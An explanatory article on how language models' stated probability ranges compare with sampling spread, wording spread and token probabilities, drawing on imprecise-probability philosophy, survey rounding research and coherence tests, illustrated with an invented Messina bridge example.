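# Comparing language models' stated probability ranges with sampling spread and token probabilities

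## Four ways to measure how sure a model is of one claim

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a user's prompt. When asked how likely a claim is, it may give one percentage or a range such as "30 to 60 percent". A range seems to express uncertainty about the probability itself. Researchers can also look for this uncertainty by repeating or rewording the question to see how much the model's percentages vary, or by examining the probabilities that the model computes for each possible number just before writing one. If these measurements disagree, the written range may be a poor measure of the model's uncertainty.

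The table gives invented results for four measurements of how sure an imaginary model is that a bridge across the Strait of Messina will carry road traffic before 2041.

| Measurement | What the user does | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated range | Asks once for a lower and an upper probability | 30 to 60 percent |
| Sampling spread | Asks for a single percentage twenty times, with the same prompt | 45 nine times, 40 five times, 50 three times, 35 twice, 42 once |
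| Wording spread | Asks in five different wordings, twenty times each, and takes the median estimate for each wording | 35, 40, 40, 50 and 55 |
| Number distribution | Reads the probabilities of the numbers that the model could write next | 0.46 for 45, 0.24 for 40, 0.15 for 50, 0.08 for 35, 0.04 for 42, 0.03 for all others |

A stated range is a lower and an upper probability that a model writes for one claim in a single answer. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) obtains such ranges by prompting the model for the smallest probability it considers plausible and the largest it considers defensible. The prompt covers several candidate answers to a question at once and requires their lower probabilities to sum to no more than 1.

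A point estimate is a single probability. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, asked models for one confidence score between 0% and 100% on claims without a settled truth value. They ran each prompt five times and took the mean to cancel out chance variation between runs. Sampling spread is this variation. The imaginary model's estimates span 15 points, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the mean) of about 4 points. Measuring wording spread also requires repeated runs, because a single estimate for each wording would mix the effect of the wording with chance variation. The imaginary model's medians for different wordings differ by up to 20 points.

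### Tokens, temperature and written reasoning

Understanding the number distribution requires knowing how a model writes. A token is a word, a number or a part of either that a model reads and writes as one unit. For the Claude models of the AI company Anthropic, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. A model writes one token at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into token probabilities, which sum to 1. These probabilities depend on the prompt and everything the model has written so far. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities. The model then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

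Temperature is a setting that makes the draw more or less random. As the programming site Real Python explains, the software divides every score by the temperature before it computes the probabilities. With $z_i$ for the score of token $i$ and $T$ for the temperature, the probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

At a temperature of 1 the imaginary model gives 0.46 to "45" and 0.24 to "40", so the first is about 1.9 times as probable as the second. Halving the temperature squares that ratio, to about 3.7, and "45" now makes up about 70 percent of the draws. This shrinks the sampling spread considerably without giving the model any new information about the bridge. At a temperature of zero the software takes the most probable token, so the spread should vanish, but in practice a little variation remains. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that repeated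 runs with the most probable token chosen at each step still differed in whether the answer was correct in 0.2 to 4.9 percent of cases.

The number distribution is the set of token probabilities at the point where the model is about to write its percentage. Freedman and Toni report one for a claim that the model considered very likely: 0.803 for 95, 0.179 for 90, 0.010 for 98, 0.007 for 85 and 0.001 for 80. They averaged these percentages, weighted by probability, and got 94. A single written answer of "95%" would not have shown that "90%" had nearly one chance in five. Outside users usually see only the most likely tokens. OpenAI's interface returns at most 20 at each position, according to its reference page *Create chat completion*.

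Two of the four measurements, sampling spread and the number distribution, are closely related. If the imaginary model writes its percentage immediately, as a single token and at a temperature of 1, the twenty point estimates are random draws from the number distribution. Since 45 has a probability of 0.46, about nine of the twenty estimates should be 45, as the table shows. The two measurements agree in this setting because of how sampling works, so their agreement is not independent evidence about the model's uncertainty.

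Token probabilities and sampling spread can differ when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In one run the model might focus on Italy's public finances and answer "30%", while in another it might focus on engineering and answer "55%". In each run, the reasoning may nearly determine the number before the model writes it. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured the entropy of the first number token after written reasoning in two OpenAI models. Entropy expresses in bits how unpredictable a token is. A fair coin toss has 1 bit, and the imaginary model's number distribution has about 2. Leaving out copied numbers, the entropy was 0.903 bits for one model and 0.683 for the other. The distribution at that token can be narrow even when answers differ widely between runs, so only repeated runs can capture variation that arises in the reasoning.

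Many strong models now reason by default, which limits what outsiders can measure. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the temperature setting and the request for token probabilities whenever a model reasons before answering, and users of GPT-6 Astra cannot turn reasoning off. Anthropic's *Migration guide* lists similar limits for Claude Opus 5, which accepts only the default temperature, reasons unless the user turns reasoning off, and by default returns none of its reasoning text. For GPT-6 Astra, outsiders can therefore measure only the stated range and the two kinds of spread, at the temperature OpenAI has chosen. The number distribution is available mainly for open models, which researchers can run themselves, and for commercial models that can still answer without reasoning.

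### Varying answers and varying estimates

A user could also ask the imaginary model to answer yes or no to whether the bridge will carry traffic before 2041. If it writes "no" twenty times out of twenty, that is consistent with estimates around 45 percent, because "no" is then the likelier answer and a model may give the likelier answer every time. Another model might write "yes" in nine runs out of twenty, yet write "45%" every time the user asks for a percentage.

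When a model is asked to simulate a chance event, how often it gives a result can differ widely from that result's probability. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, told GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to flip a coin. Each model answered "heads" in all ten runs, including the five in which the prompt specified a fair coin, and the average token probability of the answer was at least 0.998. Both models also rolled a 4 on a six-sided die every time. It is more likely that the models wrote a typical result of a coin flip than that they expected every coin to land heads, so these frequencies should not be read as probability estimates.

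Token probabilities need the same caution, because the probability of the token "no" as an answer is a different quantity from the probability of the token "45" as an estimate. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) likewise distinguishes a probability that a model prints as text from the probabilities of its tokens. Answer probabilities also shift easily with the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before those answers. The mean probability of the answer tokens was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers.

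Much of the research on repetition and rewording measures changes in answers rather than in stated confidence. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* compared pairs of answers from the model Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of test questions. Two runs of the same wording differed in correctness 6.6 percent of the time, and two different wordings differed 17.2 percent of the time. Wording mattered more than rerunning in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. This is a good reason to measure wording spread separately, but it doesn't show how many points a written percentage would move. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) is more relevant because it compared written confidence across two runs on the same questions and answers, finding a correlation of 0.63. That correlation measures how consistently the ratings line up across many questions, so it doesn't give the width of the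 spread for any one of them.

Only the variation in written percentages can be compared directly with a stated range, because both are in percentage points on the probability of one claim. The imaginary model's estimates, from 35 to 50, fall inside its stated range of 30 to 60 and cover half its width. The frequency of "yes" is a single number, so it has no width to compare.

### Ranges for probabilities and ranges for quantities

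Models also write ranges for quantities. If asked how many people live in Messina, the imaginary model might answer "between 200,000 and 240,000, with 90 percent confidence". This resembles "30 to 60 percent", but the two differ in ways that affect what an experiment can show.

A census can supply the true population, so a researcher can ask a model for ranges on many such quantities and count how often the true figure falls inside the range, which should happen about nine times in ten. Researchers can't check the range for the bridge this way, because the bridge will either carry traffic by 2041 or not, and neither outcome shows whether the right probability today was 30, 45 or 60 percent. They can check ranges for probabilities directly only where they know the chances, as with draws from an urn whose contents they have set.

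The two ranges also need different explanations. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a precise credence for every possible population of Messina would still give a wide range after leaving out the least likely 5 percent at each end, if they were unsure of the population. But a precise credence in the claim about the bridge is one number, say 0.44. If the answer is a range, it must come from something else, such as an imprecise belief, uncertainty about the right probability, or a habit of speech. This habit is common among people. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, observe that speakers use ranges to convey rough estimates and that even a figure like 65 percent is often an approximation. A model that gives good ranges for populations and dates may therefore still give uninformative ranges for probabilities.

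### Agreement, and what it would reveal

For the bridge, the four measurements roughly agree on location, with most of the figures between 35 and 55, but they disagree on width. The stated range is 30 points wide, the wording spread 20 and the sampling spread 15. Part of that disagreement depends on the experimenter's choices. A lower temperature would narrow the sampling spread, and a hundred runs instead of twenty would probably widen the gap between the lowest and highest estimates, because rare numbers would have more chances to appear.

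The format of the request can also change the estimates. Jhang compared asking for a single estimate with asking for five weighted estimates in one answer. In all 15 set-ups tested, the weighted average of the five was extreme (5 percent or lower, or 95 percent or higher) less often than the single estimate, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. The five estimates can't replace five separate runs, because each can depend on those before it.

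The other question is what agreement would reveal about the model's belief, if models have beliefs at all, which is disputed. On one of two competing accounts, the belief is a credal set, which is a set of probability functions with no weights on them. The claim about the bridge then has a lowest and a highest probability, with no value between them singled out. On the other account, the belief is a precise mixture, which is a weighted average of several probability functions. The claim then has a single probability, however far apart those functions lie.

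Either account can fit the same figures. A model with a single credence of 0.44 could produce estimates from 35 to 50 percent through response noise, which is variation in answers that does not reflect variation or imprecision in the credence. A model with a credal set from 0.30 to 0.60 could write the midpoint every time and show no sampling spread. Yang and colleagues offer a method that treats the spread as imprecision without testing whether it is noise. They pool point estimates from several models, or from several runs of one model, treat the collection as a credal set, and use its lowest and highest values as the ends of the range. For the bridge, this gives 35 to 50 percent, compared with 30 to 60 percent from the direct question, and a lower temperature would narrow the range further.

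## Credal sets and precise mixtures

A credal set is a set of probability functions that together represent one state of belief. Each function assigns a probability to every claim under consideration and obeys the rules of probability, so a function that assigns 0.3 to the claim that the Messina bridge will carry traffic before 2041 must assign 0.7 to the claim that it won't. If the imaginary model's credal set ranges from 0.3 to 0.6 for the first claim, some functions in the set assign it 0.3, some assign it 0.6 and others assign it values in between.

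The lower probability of a claim is the lowest value that any function in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. For a credal set $P$ and a claim $X$,

$$\underline{P}(X)=\inf_{p\in P}p(X),\qquad \overline{P}(X)=\sup_{p\in P}p(X),$$

where inf and sup also cover sets whose values approach a limit without reaching it. A claim's lower probability and its opposite's upper probability always add up to 1. The claim that the bridge won't carry traffic in time therefore has a lower probability of 0.4 and an upper probability of 0.7.

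The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee, where each function is one member's opinion and the whole committee represents one person's belief. In *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, Carr (2019) has the committee decide by unanimous vote, so a person considers a claim more likely than not only if every member gives it a probability above 0.5. Under this rule, the imaginary model doesn't rate the bridge claim as more likely than not, less likely than not, or exactly even.

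Some comparisons of confidence can be definite even when a credence has no definite exact value. *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (Rinard, 2013) gives the example of someday finding a four-leafed clover. Rinard is less confident of finding one than of a fair coin landing heads, and more confident of it than of pigs flying, but no exact number between those two credences is definitely Rinard's credence in finding one.

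### Averaging over possible probabilities

A second-order distribution is a probability distribution over what the probability of a claim is. It attaches a weight to each candidate function, and with weights it becomes possible to take an average. If $\mu(p)$ is the weight of the function $p$, the average is

$$p^*(X)=\sum_p \mu(p)\,p(X).$$

This average is the precise mixture, and it obeys the rules of probability just as each candidate function does.

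The bridge can meet its deadline only once, so a coin shows the difference more easily. Suppose someone has a bent coin and knows only that its chance of heads, $\theta$, lies between 0.3 and 0.6. A uniform second-order distribution gives every value in that range the same weight, and the resulting mixture gives 0.45 to heads on one toss. For two tosses, the chance of two heads is $\theta^2$, because the tosses are independent once the coin's chance is fixed. Averaging $\theta^2$ over the range gives

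$$\int_{0.3}^{0.6}\frac{\theta^2}{0.3}\,d\theta=\frac{0.6^3-0.3^3}{0.9}=0.21.$$

The mixture gives two heads a probability of 0.21, more than the 0.2025 from squaring 0.45, because a head on the first toss is evidence that the coin has one of the higher chances of heads. That first head raises the probability of another from 0.45 to 0.21/0.45, or about 0.467.

| Claim | Chance known to be 0.45 | Uniform mixture over 0.3 to 0.6 | Credal set from 0.3 to 0.6 |
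|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on one toss | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Heads on both tosses | 0.2025 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| Heads on the second toss, after heads on the first | 0.45 | 0.467 | 0.3 to 0.6 |

The credal set's range for the probability of two heads runs from 0.09 (0.3 squared) to 0.36 (0.6 squared). Someone who knew only that each toss has a probability of heads between 0.3 and 0.6 could conclude only that the probability of two heads lies between 0 and 0.6. The set gives a narrower range because each of its functions treats the tosses as independent and gives both the same probability of heads. A stated range contains only its two ends, so it holds less information than a credal set even when both ends are right.

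Averaging can also lose something that all the opinions agree on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two opinions about a pair of events. One gives each event a probability of 1/3, the other gives each 2/3, and the events are independent under both. The average gives each event a probability of 1/2, but it gives the two together 5/18 instead of the 1/4 that independence requires. A set containing just the two opinions preserves independence, because the events are independent under each of them.

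### What single outcomes can reveal

Suppose a factory makes coins whose chances of heads are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.6, and a researcher tosses each coin once. About 45 percent land heads. A factory whose coins all have a 0.45 chance of heads would produce the same result, so the researcher could not tell the factories apart, however many coins she tossed. A single yes-or-no outcome per coin reveals only the average chance. Tossing each coin twice reveals more, because 21 percent of the varied coins land heads both times, compared with 20.25 percent of the identical ones.

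*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves a similar result for models that predict quantities. A model that learns from one outcome per input can estimate only its total uncertainty. With two outcomes for the same input, it can separate randomness in the outcomes (aleatoric uncertainty) from its own lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). For the varied coins, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of a single toss is 0.2475. Of this, 0.24 comes from the randomness of tossing and 0.0075 from not knowing which coin was tossed. Most datasets contain only one outcome per input, so a model trained on them can't make this separation.

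Two outcomes per input still do not determine the shape of the second-order distribution. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) shows that $k$ outcomes per input recover the distribution's first $k$ moments, which for the coins are the averages of $\theta, \theta^2, \dots, \theta^k$. Suppose half of a factory's coins have a chance of heads of about 0.363 and the other half about 0.537. A coin drawn at random from this factory also has a 0.45 probability of landing heads once and a 0.21 probability of landing heads twice in a row, and three tosses per coin would not distinguish these coins from the evenly spread ones. With four tosses, the share of coins that land heads every time differs between the two groups by less than 0.01 percentage points.

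A joint prediction covers several outcomes at once, so it can express what single predictions leave out. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of an image for which a network assigns equal probability to two labels. If the image is ambiguous and people would label it either way at random, each of the four possible pairs of labels should get probability 1/4. If one label is right but the network lacks the data to tell which, the two matching pairs should get 1/2 each. The same paper added a small component, called an epinet, to an image classifier. The classifier's single predictions hardly changed, but its joint predictions became better than those of an ensemble of 100 networks, with a total size less than twice that of one network. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) also uses predictions of pairs of answers to separate uncertainty due to ambiguity from uncertainty due to missing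 knowledge.

To get a joint prediction from a language model, the user has to ask about both outcomes together, for example how likely it is that two projects by the same builder will both finish on time. Running a yes-or-no prompt twice doesn't produce a joint prediction. The software starts each run afresh, so the probability of two "yes" answers is the square of the probability of one.

Rewarding a model for reporting its second-order uncertainty honestly is also hard. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) cites a proof by Bengs and colleagues that no loss function (a penalty that training tries to minimise) can guarantee honest second-order predictions from ordinary outcomes. Credal sets have a similar problem. A scoring rule is strictly proper if an honest report has a better expected score than any other. Strictly proper rules exist for point estimates, but according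 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no numerical scoring rule for sets is strictly proper.

### Imprecise and indeterminate probability

A range from 0.3 to 0.6 can describe a precise credence that someone knows only roughly, or a belief with no precise credence. In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, Levi (1985) calls the first imprecise probability and the second indeterminate probability.

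With imprecise probability, the functions in the range are rival hypotheses about the person's credence, and exactly one is correct. Levi calls this the black-box reading because nobody can observe the credence clearly. With indeterminate probability, which Levi calls the permissibility reading, the belief itself allows several functions, and the person may use any of them to weigh options. Better measurement would not reduce them to one.

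Levi illustrates the difference with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3. For black, Levi holds that a rational person may have only a range, from 0 to 2/3, even with perfect self-knowledge. Refusing to name a number can come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence doesn't warrant one. Strict Bayesians, who hold that a rational person is always committed to a single probability function, attribute this refusal to poor self-knowledge or a failure to meet that commitment. Levi objects that this turns a disagreement about what belief should be like into a problem of measurement. The two views also allow different combinations of bets on the urn.

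Most of the literature now uses "imprecise probability" for both situations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so papers with "imprecise probabilities" in the title are often about what Levi called indeterminate probabilities.

The same ambiguity affects measurements of language models. If the imaginary model has a credence of 0.44 and its answers reflect it only roughly, more runs might help a researcher estimate it, but if the model's belief is indeterminate, there is no such number to find. The twenty point estimates for the bridge have a mean of about 43 percent, but this does not show that the model has a precise credence, because any list of numbers has a mean.

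Levi's distinction also helps explain why a credal set carries no weights. On the black-box reading, a weight can express how probable it is that a given function is the true one, but on the permissibility reading no function in the set is the true one, so such a weight would measure nothing. Levi therefore took the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's interest in higher-order distributions as a sign that Jeffrey was thinking of an unknown precise credence.

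### Ignorance and indifference

Equal weights express indifference, the judgement that two possibilities are equally likely, rather than ignorance, which is the lack of any basis for comparing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a behavioural test for a similar difference in how people compare options. Someone who is indifferent between two bets will choose whichever one is slightly improved, while someone who can't compare them may remain undecided even then.

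A precise credence in heads is likely to be 0.5 both for a coin that has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and for a coin about which nothing is known. A credal set can distinguish the two cases, with a value at or near 0.5 for the tested coin and a range from 0 to 1 for the unknown one.

A second-order distribution can also distinguish the tested coin from the unknown one. If someone started with a uniform distribution over all chances, one more head would raise their credence in heads from 0.5 to about 0.505 for the tested coin and 0.667 for the unknown one. Defenders of precise credences call this resistance to new evidence resiliency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that resiliency captures a real difference, but objects that it can't justify a preference for betting on the tested coin, because both credences are 0.5 when the person places the bet.

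The result of equal weighting also depends on how someone describes the unknown quantity. The bent coin's chance of heads, $\theta$, lies between 0.3 and 0.6, so the average wait for a head, $1/\theta$, lies between about 1.67 and 3.33 tosses. Spreading the weights evenly over the chance gave a mixture of 0.45. Spreading them evenly over the waiting time gives about 0.416, even though each waiting time corresponds to exactly one chance. The credal set runs from 0.3 to 0.6 under either description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Chandler's argument, based on such cases, that a single distribution can't represent suspended judgement about a quantity.

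The width of a credal set does not reliably measure how little evidence someone has. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the range may be wide even though there is plenty of evidence.

### Evidence that singles out no number

The main argument for credal sets is that evidence is often too sparse or too mixed to support one number. Elga's *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* gives a well-known example, though it rejects sets because of the bets they seem to allow. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. The evidence doesn't seem to favour 0.44 over 0.21 or 0.78 as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. Defenders of sets, including Levi and the philosopher James M. Joyce, conclude that the credence should be as unspecific as the evidence.

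Joyce also argues that precise credences commit people to surprisingly detailed opinions. With a uniform distribution over a coin's possible chances of landing heads, every number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, is equally likely. The probability of fewer than 17 heads is 17/101, slightly higher than the probability of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce doubts that someone who knows nothing about the coin has grounds for that comparison.

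Carr replies that the ends of a set are just as arbitrary as a single number. If the evidence about the bag supports a range from 0.2 to 0.8, it is hard to see why the same evidence doesn't support one from 0.2 to 0.80001. Defenders of sets could use the full range from 0 to 1 whenever they don't know the objective chance, but people rarely know objective chances, so almost every uncertain belief would then have the same range.

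Rinard argues that the full range is wrong even for someone with no relevant evidence. In Rinard's example, one urn is known to contain only green marbles, and another contains marbles of unknown colours. A rational person should be more confident of drawing green from the first urn. The committee's unanimity rule then requires every function to assign a probability below 1 to drawing green from the second, so the range can't include 1. Karge (2023), in *Second-Order Confidence in Supervaluationism*, responds to a related attack by Wilcox, who prefers equal credences when evidence is unspecific.

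In machine learning, the researcher has to choose where the set ends. In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025) include every model whose likelihood (the probability it gives to the training data) is at least a chosen fraction of the best model's. In one illustration, ten draws from a process with a true probability of 0.5 give a best estimate of 0.6. A fraction of 0.9 excludes the true value. A fraction of 0.8 would include it, but the ten draws don't determine which fraction to use.

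Defenders of credal sets might answer that the ends of the set are vague, with values near the edge counting for less than those in the middle. Carr argues that this makes the set unnecessary, because values that count for nothing can be given a weight of zero. Carr interprets the weights as the person's credences about which probabilities the evidence supports. The person can then have a precise credence about the toothpaste while being unsure whether it is the rational one. Carr deliberately doesn't say which precise credence the person should have, and concedes that defenders may have other answers.

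Rinard suggests letting an interval rule out the values outside it while leaving open what is true inside. Several intervals can then describe the same belief correctly, some more specifically than others, so nobody has to find a single correct pair of endpoints. This avoids false precision, but the interval no longer describes the belief completely.

Carr's objection removes much of the advantage that credal sets seemed to have over single numbers. Carr asks whether rationality ever forbids precise credences, so the objection doesn't show that people or models have them. Whether a particular language model has a credal set or a precise mixture is a descriptive question.

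### Information that a set leaves out

The case for second-order distributions is that some values in a range are usually more plausible than others. Someone who has studied the bridge's finances and engineering may find 0.45 much more plausible than 0.31. A credal set from 0.3 to 0.6 includes both values but doesn't record which is more plausible. A second-order distribution can record this, and can shift weight towards the probability functions that best predict new evidence. *Representing credal imprecision* connects the philosophical debate with hierarchical Bayesian models, which place one probability distribution over other distributions.

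Löhr and colleagues acknowledge that a set seems to carry less information than a distribution, but argue that it can represent ignorance better, because a distribution requires assumptions beyond which candidates are plausible. *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (2026) adds that sets are often easier to specify. Someone may be sure that 0.1 is too low for the bridge but not know whether 0.45 is twice as plausible as 0.35. To assign weights, they would have to answer that question, and they might be guessing.

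The extra information also doesn't affect a bet on a single claim if the person first averages over the weights. A distribution concentrated tightly around 0.45 and one spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.6 give the same probability of heads on the next toss, and so the same expected payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone could use the weights differently when making decisions, but this would depart from standard theory as much as using a set does. Gärdenfors and Sahlin combine the two approaches by adding an index of reliability to a set of probabilities, and Lyon does so by adding a best guess, as in the answer "30 to 60 percent, most likely 45".

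*Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compared the two approaches by building both from the same predictions. The distribution gave each prediction equal weight, while the credal set used the range of probabilities for each possible answer. Neither was consistently better, and the results depended on the measure of uncertainty used with each. The choice mattered more for recognising inputs unlike the training data than for deciding when to withhold a prediction.

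## What a stated range means

The two numbers in the answer "30 to 60 percent" can mean several things. They could be the ends of a credal set, the ends of an interval containing most of a second-order distribution, or a loose way of writing 45 percent. The table gives five readings of the range for the bridge claim.

| Reading | What 30 and 60 are | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | The lowest and highest probabilities that the evidence allows | The range narrows as relevant evidence comes in |
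| Betting prices | The most the model would pay, and the least it would accept, for a ticket worth 100 cents if the bridge opens in time | The model neither buys nor sells at prices between 30 and 60 cents |
| Quantiles | Points that cut off, for example, the lowest and highest 5 percent of a second-order distribution | A request for a 50 percent interval produces a narrower range than a request for a 90 percent interval |
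| Rounding | A rough version of a single estimate | Asked for an exact figure, the model gives one and drops the range |
| Hedging habit | A form of words that suits uncertain topics | The width depends on topic and phrasing more than on evidence |

Probability bounds are usually linked to betting prices. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) gives the example of betting on a six without knowing which of several different dice will be rolled. If the bet pays $1, the buying price should equal the lowest probability of a six among the dice, and the selling price the highest. With a precise credence of 0.45, both prices would be 45 cents. But traders also leave a gap between their prices out of caution or to make a profit, so a gap alone doesn't show that a trader's belief is imprecise.

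The quantile reading requires specifying how much of the distribution lies outside the range. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) interprets models' ranges for quantities this way, as intervals of a subjective distribution. For probabilities, the five weighted estimates that Jhang requested come closest to a written second-order distribution. If the imaginary model wrote 30, 40, 45, 50 and 60 percent with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the mean would be 45 percent and the standard deviation about 7 points.

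If such weights describe real uncertainty about the probability, a wider spread should go with a larger change when new evidence arrives. In an exploratory analysis, Jhang found this pattern in three of seven set-ups (one with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two with Gemini 3.8 Flash), with rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.31. In the other four, the correlation was weak and may have been zero. The written spread is therefore slightly informative in some models.

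A model could learn a habit of hedging from human text. Ulmer and colleagues note that people hedge out of politeness, especially towards someone of higher status, and when the consequences are serious. They also found that the hedges of five commercial models depended heavily on the conversation and the subject area. Developers can also train the habit directly. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) assigns a fixed phrase to each band of model confidence, based on a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 common expressions. A learned hedge can therefore be informative if training ties it to something that varies with the model's uncertainty.

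### Rounding and ranges in surveys

Survey researchers have the same problem with people, who tend to answer percent-chance questions in multiples of 5 and 10, especially 0, 50 and 100. In 2010 the economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari proposed inferring how coarsely a person rounds from their answers to many questions, then treating each answer as an interval. If someone answers only in multiples of ten, their "40 percent" could mean anything from 35 to 45 percent.

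The same approach could work for language models. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) mentions a benchmark in which models' written probabilities clustered on round values. Nineteen of the imaginary model's twenty answers were multiples of five. The other was "42", which suggests that the model can use steps finer than five.

Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, added questions to the 2016 Health and Retirement Study, a survey of Americans aged 50 and over, and analysed the answers of 1,255 people without dementia. They asked each person for the percent chance of developing dementia. Those who gave a number then said whether it was exact or rounded, and those who had rounded could replace it with an exact number or a range.

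About 35 percent of respondents said their first number was exact, 14 percent had rounded a single probability, and 47 percent gave a range. The rest didn't fit any of these groups. The median range was 20 points wide, and a tenth of the ranges were at least 80 points wide. The follow-up question gave "between 30 and 40 percent" as one example, which may have encouraged some of the ten-point ranges.

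The first number alone didn't show what kind of belief lay behind it. Among people who first answered 50 percent, 28 percent called it exact, 24 percent had rounded, and 48 percent gave a range, almost the same share as in the whole sample. This counts against some researchers' suggestion that people answer "50 percent" when they have no idea. A separate analysis by the same three economists found that people round more between 25 and 75 percent than near the ends of the scale, so a number like 45 is especially hard to interpret.

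Many of the ranges also excluded the person's own first estimate, so a stated range that excludes the point estimate would not be unique to models.

A researcher could put the same follow-up questions to a model. If the model had rounded, it should reply with a single exact number, and if it had meant the range as bounds, it should reply with a range. However, the model's report that it rounded is also generated text, and may be no more reliable than the original range. Giustinelli and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. They assumed that people's later answers expressed their true expectations, and acknowledged that they couldn't observe the thinking behind those answers.

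### The range for the opposite claim

The bounds reading fails a simple test if a model's ranges for a claim and its negation don't match. If the model gives "30 to 60 percent" for the bridge opening in time, it must give "40 to 70 percent" for the bridge not opening in time. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) states the general form of this rule. The two ranges must have the same width, and their midpoints must add up to 100 percent.

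The betting prices show that some failures are worse than others. Each ticket below pays 100 cents if its claim is true and nothing otherwise.

| Range for "will open" | Range for "won't open" | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 60 | 40 to 70 | The ranges are coherent |
| 30 to 60 | 30 to 60 | The ranges conflict, but nobody can exploit them for a certain profit |
| 60 to 80 | 50 to 70 | The model pays up to 110 cents for two tickets that are together worth exactly 100 |

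In the middle row, the model would sell a "won't open" ticket for 60 cents. It would then gain 60 cents if the bridge opened and lose 40 if it didn't, just as if it had bought a "will open" ticket for 40 cents. But according to its first range, it would pay at most 30 cents for that ticket. Both answers allow a credal set from 0.4 to 0.6, so at least one was wider than it should have been.

Point estimates fail the test more easily than ranges do, because a bettor can guarantee a profit whenever the estimates for an event and its complement don't add up to 100 percent. Wide enough ranges can absorb such errors. A model that answered "0 to 100 percent" to every question would always pass, but its answers would give the user no information.

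The bounds and price readings require "40 to 70 percent" for the negation. The quantile reading does too if the range leaves out equal shares at each end, because the lowest values for the claim correspond to the highest values for its negation. A hedge that depends only on the topic would more likely produce "30 to 60 percent" both times. Failing the test is therefore evidence against the first three readings in the table, but passing it doesn't show which of them is right. A range that extends 15 points either side of a coherent point estimate would also pass.

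Researchers have mostly tested point estimates, with mixed results. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, for the probability that a label applied to a text and, separately, for the probability that it didn't. The two written probabilities should sum to 1, but across 480 pairs the sum was off by 0.122 on average. It was off by more than 0.1 in only 12 percent of the pairs, so a few large errors account for much of the average. GPT-5 met the same condition almost perfectly in another study they cite. Errors of 12 points at the ends of a range only 30 points wide would be serious.

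Asking related questions in one prompt can make a model's stated probabilities more coherent. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock and calculated the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading at the models' probabilities. This profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 per unit staked. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, asking about an event and its complement together reduced the profit, and asking about all 14 related events at once brought it close to zero. This model gave the same answer in all five runs 95 percent of the time, so random variation between runs explains little of its incoherence.

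A fair test of ranges should therefore ask about the claim and its negation in separate sessions, so the model can't get one answer by subtracting the other from 100. Andrews and Sarkar also point out that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to beliefs.

The test also applies when one claim implies another. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) checks whether a model's probabilities for six nested events are in the right order. Since a bridge that opens before 2041 has also opened before 2046, each end of the range for 2046 should be at least as high as the corresponding end for 2041.

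### How stated widths respond to ambiguity and evidence

Yang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on stated ranges. They ask for the smallest plausible and the largest defensible probability, which fits the bounds reading. They also require the lower probabilities to add up to no more than 1, which fits this reading too, because no probability function could satisfy lower bounds with a higher sum. If an answer breaks this rule, the software asks again. This makes the ranges usable, but it also means that ranges that follow the rule aren't evidence of a coherent belief.

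For a single answer, the uncertainty score is the width of its range. For a whole question, it is 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities. The bridge question has two possible answers with lower probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, so the score is 0.3, the same as the width of each range. With more than two answers, this score is an upper limit on the widest range for any combination of them. Computing that widest range exactly would take much longer.

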